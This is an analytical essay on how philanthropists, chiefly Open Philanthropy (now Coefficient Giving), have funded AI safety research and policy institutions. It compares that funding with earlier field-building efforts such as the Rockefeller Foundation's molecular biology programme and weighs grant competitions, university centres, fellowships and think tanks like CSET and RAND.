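When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it began offering free advice to anyone planning to give away a large sum. In the new name, "co" stands for working with several donors and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness. The staff had already been advising outside donors for about two years. Those donors had given more than $300 million, including over $200 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 total.

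That was about a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, but it did little for AI safety because the outside money had gone mostly to global health. Forbes named Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, the wife of Google's co-founder Larry Page, among the donors who helped start two funds of more than $100 million each, one to fight lead poisoning and the other to promote economic growth and scientific progress. Tuna said that most of these partners did not belong to the effective altruism community. Newcomers may have started with global health because donors can see the results of work such as removing lead from spices.

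### Dependence on one couple

AI safety therefore still relies heavily on funding from Moskovitz and Tuna. Public figures and estimates for the main funders add up to about $550 million in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70 percent. The sum is approximate because funders sometimes give to one another and some grants never become public. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it sometimes enters areas with virtually no other funding, and it considers that lack of funding a sign of both promise and uncertainty.

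Because Coefficient Giving is the main funder, its staff have a good deal of influence over which ideas survive. A researcher they turn down has few other places to seek funding, and one they support has a reason not to criticise them. Open Philanthropy observed that its interest in a cause strongly affects the opportunities it finds there, because people propose projects once they know money is available.

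The foundation replies that it deliberately supports people who disagree with it and with each other. Berger and Oehlsen gave the example of two papers, from groups Open Philanthropy had funded, on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other, from the research institute RAND, found that current models did not add much to the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest to challenge its own views on AI and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose paper strongly disputed them. Berger and Oehlsen called on other philanthropists to enter the field.

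This is a decent answer to the charge that the money buys agreement. It doesn't address the financial risk, because even grantees who disagree with one another would all lose their funding if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds. Reid wrote that giving had accelerated recently primarily because the couple wanted to spend faster, and they could also choose to slow down. A shortage of money is less of a worry, since Forbes put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025 and their foundation's assets at about another $10 billion.

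Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding will probably fall even as its spending grows. The same public estimates put AI safety funding for 2026 at nearly $1.8 billion, of which Coefficient Giving would provide $1 billion, a little over half. Much of the rest would come from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and from OpenAI's foundation. But new donors may not make the field more secure if they all depend on the same industry. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warned that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also heavily exposed to AI.

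Coefficient Giving is already spending in anticipation of new donors, because it thinks organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. The new money may arrive later than people excited about Anthropic's listing expect. Many of the company's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

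## Earlier foundations that set out to create a scientific field

When Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016, he saw plenty of precedent for steadily supporting a young field long before it could show results. His staff were already looking for past cases in which philanthropists had helped a technical field grow. Field builders often cite molecular biology, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded from 1933 to 1951.

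### Warren Weaver's programme

The Rockefeller Foundation and its sister boards spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, almost all of it on buildings and endowments at a few universities. In *The Management of Science*, Robert Kohler (1976) attributed this partly to the officers' fear that the public would accuse a rich family's foundation of telling scientists what to study. They gave money to whole institutions, which then decided how to use it. By the mid-1920s American universities had grown too large for a fixed endowment to influence all of academic science. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the boards into one foundation and gave its officers more freedom to plan research.

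Warren Weaver joined in 1932 to run the natural sciences division. He had worked in mathematics and physics at the University of Wisconsin and had no training in biology. He first proposed a broad programme that included psychology, the atmosphere and the structure of matter. The foundation's president, Max Mason, cut most of it, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934, when the Depression had reduced the foundation's income. The remaining programme used physics and chemistry to study life. In 1938 Weaver called this "molecular biology", and Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, credits him as the first to use the term for a broad research programme.

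Weaver's money paid for several kinds of work:

- Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins a liquid so fast that large molecules in it separate. Rockefeller grants also paid for some of the first of these machines in the United States.
- Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh used radioactive isotopes in physiology. An isotope behaves chemically like the ordinary form of an element, but scientists can detect it and so follow it through a living body.
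- William Astbury studied large biological molecules by X-ray crystallography, which reveals how atoms are arranged from the way a sample scatters X-rays.
- Young scientists received fellowships to train in what Weaver then called "vital processes".

Weaver preferred project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. They often went to teams of physical scientists and biologists, whose universities paid the overheads. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects. At the average rate these would have cost about $260,000 a year, while the Rockefeller boards had previously spent more than $2 million a year on science. The programme grew more expensive after 1936, when larger grants to institutions became possible again.

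Weaver spent this money cautiously. He preferred biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had departments, recruits and a record of success. He left most research on nutrition to government agencies and drug companies and funded only the biochemistry of vitamins. In 1938 he called biophysics "an orphan subject", because young physicists avoided a profession with so few permanent jobs. Changing that would have required new chairs, laboratories and years of recruitment, which the foundation was unwilling to take on. Field builders cite Weaver as a model, but he declined to build a field that barely existed, and AI safety in 2015 looked more like biophysics than biochemistry.

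Weaver was less cautious in what he promised. In a 1934 report to the trustees, he asked whether genetics might allow people to "breed, in the future, superior men" and whether science could bring sex under rational control. Fosdick warned him not to be too zealous. In 1937 Fosdick moved research on sex and hormones to the medical division, and Weaver was rather relieved, because those subjects had gone out of fashion. The programme's lasting reputation rests on its chemistry and genetics, not on the "new science of Man" he had used to promote it.

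Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, led a review of the programme in 1934. He objected that scientists would choose topics in order to win grants and that Weaver's officers might impose their own ideas on laboratories. Fosdick had the same worry, writing that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. Open Philanthropy later noticed a similar effect with its own causes. Fosdick still backed Weaver, but told the officers to choose projects more strictly.

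### Did the money create the field?

The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* claims that the foundation established the field "almost singlehandedly". Admirers often support such claims by counting Nobel prizes. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, says that 17 of 18 prize-winning molecular biologists received Rockefeller money, while *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, a post on the Progress Forum, gives 15 of 18. Both figures count only winners, so they leave out the grantees who discovered little and can't show which winners would have succeeded with someone else's money. Weaver was good at spotting talented people, so he would have funded many future laureates even if his grants had made no difference to them.

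In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the usual account of the Rockefeller Foundation's role in molecular biology. García Deister (2011) describes the debate that followed in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular*. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation was one of the steadiest funders of biology between 1930 and 1960. She argued that it had funded the spread of physicists' techniques into biology, which she called a "colonisation", and that this sped up the molecular study of life. But molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s, after the Second World War had changed who paid for science and why. In her view, the foundation's contribution to that later step was more apparent than real.

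Edward Yoxen, John Fuerst, Richard Olby and Ditta Bartels wrote replies disputing Abir-Am's account. Yoxen thought that Weaver's division had supplied instruments and also changed what biologists accepted as an explanation, by choosing which problems to fund. Fuerst likewise held that physics had helped define the new field's problems as well as supplying its tools. In a later book, Kohler argued instead that Weaver cared less about particular problems than about helping individuals who worked across disciplines.

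García Deister used a famous discovery to test the idea that the problems were chosen in advance. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how a bacterium controls the genes it needs to digest lactose. A protein attaches to the DNA and blocks those genes until lactose disables the protein. Historians often present this as the answer to the kind of fundamental biological problem the foundation had set out to solve. García Deister objected that such accounts read the later success back into the 1930s and give the new discipline a founding myth.

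Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a field. If a field means a way of working, the evidence for Weaver's influence is good. Kohler found that the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent among the grant recipients. Most of the money for biochemistry went to chemists, physicists, physiologists and others from outside the discipline, and by the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. If a field means departments, degrees and a shared identity, the case is weaker, because government and industry were paying for the work on a larger scale by the 1950s. Geneticists and embryologists were also calling for more chemistry in their subjects before Weaver arrived, so the idea did not originate with him.

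In 1936 he wrote that much of the money had increased the quantity of research without changing its nature, and that the programme's deeper success was still mostly potential. Most plausibly, he sped up a change that had already begun and influenced who took part in it. Nobody can say by how many years, because there is no way to observe how the field would have developed without Rockefeller money.

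### Muehlhauser's search for precedents

Open Philanthropy's own study came out in April 2017, almost a year after the organisation committed to AI. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons for a field like AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. He chose cases that seemed similar and had helpful written sources. The candidates came from Open Philanthropy's earlier research, staff suggestions, his own knowledge and *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, the Philanthropy Roundtable's collection of notable giving. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and seven other cases more quickly.

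His main conclusion was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods for building a field, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, and that these methods often work. The table compares three of his cases with Weaver's programme.

| Field | What funders paid for | Known sums | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Instruments, fellowships, joint projects | Roughly $260,000 a year for the first 39 projects | Biologists already wanted more chemistry |
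| Bioethics | Two research institutes, courses, a journal | $10 million to $20 million, late 1960s to 1970s | Medical scandals, and doctors who neglected the subject |
| Law and economics | Seminars, fellowships, law school centres | At least $4.45 million, 1985 to 1989 | Many easy discoveries were still available |
| Geriatrics in the United States | Training, research, teaching materials | $451 million by 2012 | A large generation was growing old |

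In bioethics, these methods reinforced one another. The Kennedy Institute opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required one. Teachers needed a textbook, and scholars from the institute had already written one. Doctors had not written a competing textbook because there had been no market for it. The early bioethicists also became the experts whom courts and government commissions consulted.

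Respected early members mattered a great deal in law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, ran economics seminars for professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. Manne's students came because the seminars were interesting, and formed a network almost by accident. The Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, then paid for centres at elite law schools, and other schools felt they had to keep up. Of 33 people who received Olin fellowships to study law after economics, 16 found academic posts.

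Muehlhauser thought bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but said it was hard to know, and he considered those donors lucky that their money had such a large effect. He warned that his impressions of the other cases were even more likely to be wrong. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, which includes law and economics, and relied mostly on one historian, Steven Teles.

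The way he found his cases is a bigger weakness. People write histories of fields that succeeded, and a collection of notable philanthropy is bound to favour gifts that turned out well. As an invented example, if 100 foundations tried to build a field, 20 succeeded, and historians wrote about 15 of the successes and five of the failures, a reader of those histories would think the methods work three times in four instead of one time in five. The foundations that failed probably paid for fellowships and conferences too, so finding these methods in every success is weak evidence that they caused it.

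Some programmes also end before anyone can judge them, sometimes because new managers have a different plan. The Ford Foundation's behavioural sciences programme began in 1951 under Bernard Berelson and closed in 1957, although the research centre it had founded near Stanford University survived. In the mid-1920s, Edwin Embree organised the Rockefeller boards' human biology programme around human genetics, race and brain research. It ended in the 1928 reorganisation, partly because Fosdick didn't want a programme built around a specific problem.

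### Molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser did include two fields that barely grew. One was cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. The other was molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler and a few supporters had promoted since the mid-1980s. Drexler imagined tiny machines called assemblers that would build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time.

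Supporters of both ideas wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and journalists paid attention. Chemists resented the publicity for something without convincing science behind it, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. Supporters also spoke dismissively of the established sciences, from which they most needed recruits. Scientists responded by keeping them out. When the American government created its National Nanotechnology Initiative, officials largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

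A simpler explanation is that scientists doubted the machines could ever work. Muehlhauser acknowledged this and said he was very uncertain whether publicity and rudeness had made much difference. The detailed evidence of hostility concerns cryonics and comes mainly from a cryonicist, who may be biased.

The AI case offers some evidence that publicity doesn't always hurt a field's scientific reputation. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also reached general readers, but it made the subject more respectable among scientists, perhaps because Stuart Russell took up the argument. Chemists gave Drexler's assemblers much less support of that kind.

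### What carries over to AI safety

Weaver's simplest method was to pay skilled people from a neighbouring field to work on new problems. It suits AI safety well because machine learning researchers already have the tools, just as physicists did in 1933. But Weaver could expect a new instrument to produce striking results in biology almost every time, and other scientists could check those results. A safety method that works on today's AI may fail on a more capable system, so early success is weaker evidence that funders are supporting the right work.

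Time is another difference. Weaver's programme lasted 18 years, and James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA two years after it ended. Open Philanthropy first spent money on AI safety in 2015, and Berger and Oehlsen gave forecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence as 2033, 18 years later.

AI companies spend far more on AI research than philanthropists do, but government and industry also outspent the foundations when Weaver was making grants in the 1930s. As Kohler pointed out, government and industry designed and carried out the research they paid for, which left the foundations as the most important patrons of university science. The greater difference is in access to research tools. Weaver could buy a university an ultracentrifuge, but no donor can buy it the most advanced AI model if the company that owns the model refuses to share it.

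American bioethicists gained authority because the country's main medical association had left doctors to settle ethical questions for themselves. In Europe, medical societies kept control of the subject and bioethicists remained second-tier advisers, according to the historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, so outside researchers may also remain second-tier advisers unless governments want independent experts.

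Companies are more likely to pay for safety work that helps them. Muehlhauser thought neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, had spread largely because its policies benefited the businesses and rich people who could fund it. Companies gain from research that makes their systems more reliable, but a finding that a system is too dangerous to release costs its maker money. Karnofsky's worry that companies would leave philanthropists nothing useful to do therefore applies less to research that might produce such findings. Weaver's approach to nutrition would point philanthropists towards that research.

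## Paying universities to study AI safety

The physicists and biologists Weaver funded already worked in university laboratories, but in 2015 Karnofsky and his staff found that mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to AI risk. A student who wanted to study it needed a supervisor, money to live on and a conference where other researchers would discuss the results. Each was hard to find without the others, so donors tried to supply all three.

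### The 2015 competition

Musk's gift paid for the first formal grant competition in the field. As the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) explains, the institute planned to award about $6 million to researchers at universities and other nonprofits, for projects of up to three years. The judging had four stages:

- By 1 March 2015, applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV.
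- A panel invited roughly the strongest quarter, as the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that month, to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May.
- Outside experts reviewed those proposals in confidence.
- A panel of scientists ranked them and adjusted the budgets, and the institute announced the winners on 1 July.

Judges looked for the most expected good per dollar, so a project that would probably fail could win if its success would matter enough. The institute ruled out research that aimed only to make AI more capable. It also wanted work that was too speculative or long-term for the usual funders, and said that suitable projects would generally be unlikely to win grants from the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American university research, or DARPA, the US military's research agency.

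About 300 researchers applied to the Future of Life Institute for a total of $105 million, according to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). The institute awarded $7.1 million to 37 projects, so about one applicant in eight received a grant. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a lower total of $6.5 million, perhaps because the institute did not pay out everything it had planned.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, about a sixth of the announced total. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's money was awkward to spend on its own because the institute had to spread it evenly over three years. If the panel chose a one-year project, the money reserved for the next two years had no project to fund. Open Philanthropy could fund the shorter projects, and its staff persuaded many other applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

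The grant also brought Open Philanthropy into the judging. Dario Amodei, one of its advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy's staff believed the panel would otherwise have dropped. Ten of these reached the second round and four won funding. Many of the people involved knew each other. MIRI submitted two proposals while its director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The Centre for Effective Altruism also submitted two, and one of its trustees, Beckstead, took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, which were hard to avoid in such a small field.

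The winners included Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy. Three teams studied how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them. Some of the money went outside universities. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant, and *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports receiving $49,310, enough to keep a part-time researcher for about a year on a project about when human-level AI might arrive.

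Malay Mail (2015) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said all the investment until then had gone into making systems more intelligent. This was true only of mainstream academic research, because Thiel, Tallinn and MIRI's other donors had been funding safety work for years.

The rules may have put off some of the academics the institute most wanted. It limited overheads, the charge a university adds for buildings and administration, to 15 percent, and some applicants did not know whether they had to negotiate this with their university. It had advertised grants of $100,000 to $500,000 but then told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy couldn't ask why, but it thought the low budgets might have contributed, and might also explain why few winners worked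 on deep learning. This gap mattered because deep learning is the method behind today's most capable AI systems.

### A centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who cared as much about the risks that most worried it. Russell had also co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, which made it harder to dismiss the subject as a concern only of outsiders. Seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined him.

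One of the centre's planned topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches people act and works out what reward would explain their behaviour, instead of being given a reward to pursue. If it sees a nurse ignore a ringing phone to help a patient who has fallen, it can infer that the patient matters more than the phone. But if the nurse doesn't hear the phone on another day, the program may conclude that she doesn't care about calls. The centre therefore also planned to study what human inconsistency means for machines that learn this way.

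Russell expected to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in the first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant covered about $1.1 million a year, and most of his other funding already had a use. Open Philanthropy's staff recorded a 50 percent chance that within two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of their technical advisers considered reasonably good. Unlike the spending target, the second condition depended on the opinion of advisers whom Open Philanthropy had chosen.

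Open Philanthropy added $200,000 in November 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. In January 2021 it recommended a renewal of $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The three grants total $17.7 million. The renewal comes to about $2.4 million a year, a third of the budget Russell had once hoped to reach.

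### Professors or committed outsiders

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), who by then was running Open Philanthropy's AI grants, explained why the organization put so much effort into universities. Machine learning departments already had people with the right skills. Doctoral students could start on safety problems at once, so he thought paying them was among the best ways to produce experts even if powerful AI arrived soon. He added that a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing.

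The second large academic grant Dewey described, after Berkeley's, went to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. Other professors received planning grants, which gave them and Open Philanthropy's staff time to find out whether their interests overlapped. Dewey preferred to build a relationship with each professor because the problems he cared about were unusual and hard to explain.

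He admitted nobody knew how hard these problems were. Some researchers told him making AI useful would solve them along the way, while others saw a long list of questions that no one knew how to approach. He thought if the first group was right, the money would have done little harm.

The alternative was to pay people outside universities who already cared about AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of the competition found that eight of the 37 grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. Professors, by contrast, may consider safety only because of a grant, and only for long enough to write the application. Grace's grant shows that money still matters to committed people, because without it a project may have nobody to work on it.

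Open Philanthropy funded both university and independent researchers. Dewey's strongest argument for universities was that they could increase the number of researchers, because a professor can train new ones every year, while a small independent group has to recruit them from elsewhere.

### Doctoral fellowships

A research grant usually pays a professor, who then pays students to work on the project. Open Philanthropy wanted students to have more freedom, so in 2018 it began paying some of them directly. According to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, staff looked for academic excellence, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to the student's research. Fellows could then decide which research would be most valuable.

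| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | more than 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | not stated | 11 | $1,840,000 |

The five classes add up to 40 fellows and about $8.7 million. For 2021, Good Ventures first listed five fellows and $1.3 million, and Open Philanthropy later reduced both figures. Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of the 2022 fellows equally with the Future of Life Institute, which partly explains why that year's class, the largest, was not the most expensive.

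Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020. This suggests that students no longer thought an interest in AI's long-term effects would embarrass them, although the five years of funding could also explain the increase.

The early fellows had varied interests. In the 2018 class, Noam Brown had built the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Jon Gauthier studied how people learn language. None of the seven profiles from that year mentions aligning AI with human values or preferences. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* describes seven of that year's eleven fellows as working on aligning AI with human values, preferences or reasoning. Some of that change may be fashion, since "alignment" had become a common word. But several of the later fellows had specific plans. Erik Jenner, for example, planned to find methods that would still work on arbitrarily powerful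 systems.

### The National Science Foundation programme

The 2015 competition was meant for research that the National Science Foundation would not support. In February 2023 the foundation announced a safety programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The negotiations had taken a year, according to the forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*. The programme offered $10 million a year for two years, and Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of the planned total. If the other $15 million would otherwise have paid for research unrelated to safety, each dollar from Open Philanthropy added three government dollars to safety research.

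The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set stricter conditions than the 2015 call. Applicants had to define precisely what "safe" meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would be safe, and test this. Grants of up to $800,000 could last three years. Teams that experimented on an actual system could receive up to $1.5 million over four years. The foundation refused proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy. It also excluded defence against deliberate attackers, which left out much of the danger from misuse.

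In October 2023, the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* announced the first round of 11 awards, worth $10.9 million. At least six concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for instance, planned to generate rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software. Only two projects dealt mainly with generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. A Harvard team sought mathematical assurances that such systems would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and Illinois worked on checking and enforcing limits on the systems' output.

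The foundation, a government agency with its own reviewers, agreed to pay for research on AI safety, which is the clearest sign that the subject became respectable. However, the agreed definition of safety was broad enough to include power grids, and the methods that make a grid safe may do little to control an AI system that can make its own plans. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and the foundation has since archived the call.

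### Salaries and computers

In 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them, more than five times what the 2015 competition awarded. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly supports academic research. It made 27 AI safety grants worth about $10 million in 2025 and may give about $20 million in 2026.

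These larger sums buy less than the comparison suggests, because the research has become more expensive. Much of the early work needed little more than a mathematician's time. Many of the 2015 projects cost about $60,000 a year, which surprised Open Philanthropy's staff, who expected a single graduate student to cost more. Experiments on large models also need expensive computing, which a university group must fund on top of its students' pay.

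Companies also compete for the same students. When Open Philanthropy chose its 2018 fellows, Chris Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind while finishing his doctorate, and Gauthier had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI. Amodei, who had helped choose the 2015 winners, now runs a company that hires people like them. A graduate who joins a company's safety team may do more useful work there than in a university, with better access to the most capable models. But Dewey's plan depended on graduates becoming professors and training the next group of students, which those who leave for companies can't do.

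Coefficient Giving now puts more money into specialist nonprofits. Its recent commitment to Redwood Research is worth about $35 million a year, nearly 15 times as much per year as the Berkeley centre's renewal.

### Old work under a new name

Researchers who need money can describe their existing work in whatever words a funder likes. Simon Flexner had made much the same complaint about Weaver's programme in 1934. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy, the funder in this case, also reported growing concern about proposals that addressed safety only nominally while the researchers carried on with work they would have done anyway.

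The 2015 grant rules made it easy for applicants to continue their existing research. One suggested topic was proving that a system has certain formal properties, which some computer scientists had been doing for ordinary software for decades. Applicants also had to explain how the proposal fitted into their current research, which rewarded continuity.

Funders have three replies. Dewey argues that staff who know a professor well can tell a real change of direction from a change of wording. He reported that academics at an Open Philanthropy workshop took up problems close to their old ones, but approached them in a way closer to what safety might require. However, his audience was made up of grantees and people hoping for grants, so they had good reason to seem interested.

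The second reply is to write tighter rules, as the National Science Foundation did. This excludes work unrelated to safety, but not a robotics group that had always studied safety and would have continued without the grant.

The third argument is that existing work may be exactly what the field needs. A method for spotting unfamiliar data that helps to catch a dangerous AI system is useful whatever its inventor used to call it. This justifies the research, but it justifies the grant only if the money led to more of that research or brought it to the attention of people who could use it.

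A fair test would compare what the winners of the 2015 competition and the roughly 40 applicants who lost in the second round published before and after it. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't easily do this.

### What the counts show

After a year and a half, about halfway through the longest grants, the 2015 winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, a little over one per project, and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The papers show that the researchers were working and that other academics were willing to publish the results, but not how many would have appeared without the grants. The workshop count is a weak measure of influence because it includes workshops that people only attended.

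Open Philanthropy's staff also judged the projects, with low confidence. They thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. They might have funded another nine directly, and these seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. These 13 made up about a third of the 37 projects. Of the about eight that won only because Open Philanthropy added money, six had gone fairly well after a year and two had made less progress than expected. These opinions are more informative than the number of papers, but Open Philanthropy was assessing its own decision.

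Adding up each programme's trainees counts some people more than once. Cynthia Chen, Jenner and Lauro Langosco, all 2022 fellows, had earlier worked with the Berkeley centre or been interns there, which suggests that the centre was attracting young researchers as intended.

Where people go next is better evidence of whether a field can sustain itself. CHAI (2021), the Berkeley centre, reported what five people did next. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT and Karthika Mohan at Oregon State University, where they could supervise their own students. The others joined Google Research, joined the self-driving car company Cruise, and began a master's degree in Zurich. Five people are too few to generalise from, and a job title doesn't show whether someone still works on safety.

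The competition also affected people who received none of its money. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the institute's 2015 open letter, and Russell pressed for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that senior academics might have more influence over government funders than it had assumed. If so, a grant to someone like Russell may be most valuable for keeping him working on the subject, an effect that counting papers would not measure.

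By 2026, AI safety had become an ordinary specialty in at least one leading department. Berkeley's AI research lab listed it among its new doctoral graduates' fields, alongside robotics and computer vision (BAIR, 2026). Berkeley is also where one would most expect this, since it had received $17.7 million in grants for AI safety work.

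## Funding AI policy institutions, from CSET onward

A safer way to build AI is of little use if companies ignore it and officials know too little to object. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made its largest AI grant up to that time, to launch a think tank. It gave Georgetown University, in Washington, $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). That was nearly ten times the first grant to Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley.

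A foundation can't vote on a bill or write a regulation, so it has to influence policy through other people. It funds an institution, which hires staff whom officials already trust. They publish research and brief the officials who want it. Some of the staff, and some of the younger people they train, later take government jobs and bring their ideas with them. From the start, CSET's goals included briefings with practical policy options and preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community".

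### Why a security centre at Georgetown

CSET is part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. According to Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019), the center would use the university's networks in security policy to advise American and foreign policymakers. A new independent group would probably have needed years to build the same contacts.

Open Philanthropy chose a security centre because it believed that many security officials confused being ahead in technology with being safe. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had made the same criticism in a report called *Technology Roulette*. If two rival countries both rely on AI to warn them of an attack, the one with the better system can still get a false alarm. If each also fears losing its weapons to a first strike, each has a reason to fire early. Being ahead removes neither danger, and rushing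 to get ahead can make both worse. Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had paid for outreach about Danzig's report, so it was justifying the grant partly with an argument it had already helped to spread.

Security officials were unlikely to accept this from a Silicon Valley foundation, but they might accept it from Jason Matheny. He had run the American intelligence services' research agency and sat on a national commission on AI that Congress created in 2018. He had also worked for years in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with a given sum. Its staff checked his reputation in private conversations with defence and intelligence leaders, but outsiders cannot verify what was said.

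Several of his first hires knew China well. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. One of CSET's main tasks was to assess technology in countries that interested American policymakers, and these hires suggest that China was the top priority.

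Open Philanthropy listed the risks that advice about such a poorly understood technology might be premature and that CSET might attract regulation too early. It did not list the danger that most obviously follows from treating AI as a security issue, which is that research on Chinese technology can persuade officials that they are in a race as well as help them avoid one. Open Philanthropy itself thought that single-minded pursuit of superiority could make the worst risks much worse.

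Another risk on the list was that Matheny might leave, which would require Open Philanthropy to reconsider its support. He left for the White House and later became president of RAND, a large research institute that advises the government. Open Philanthropy also funded him there. CSET received another $8 million in January 2021, mainly for work on security and AI, according to Good Ventures, and $38.9 million over three years that August. CSET put the last grant at $42 million and said it brought the center's total funding above $100 million, enough to last through 2025.

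### RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI

Open Philanthropy let Matheny spend its gifts to RAND at his discretion. It first gave $5.5 million in April 2023, which he used for a policy training programme and a research fund. Six months later it gave another $10.5 million, part of which paid for a new centre on China and supported RAND's graduate school, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

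Smaller gifts followed. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists $2.5 million in April 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million that July and later added $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025. Separately, Open Philanthropy gave $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work.

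Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles tax filings, lists $39.3 million in grants to RAND in 2023 and 2024 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That is nearly four-fifths of the $50 million it found from all grantmakers. The filings leave out government contracts, so they don't show what share of RAND's total funding came from the couple.

If the person matters more than the project, as hits-based giving encourages funders to think, the arrangement makes sense. But it makes the results harder to judge, because nobody outside RAND can compare what Matheny did with what he had promised.

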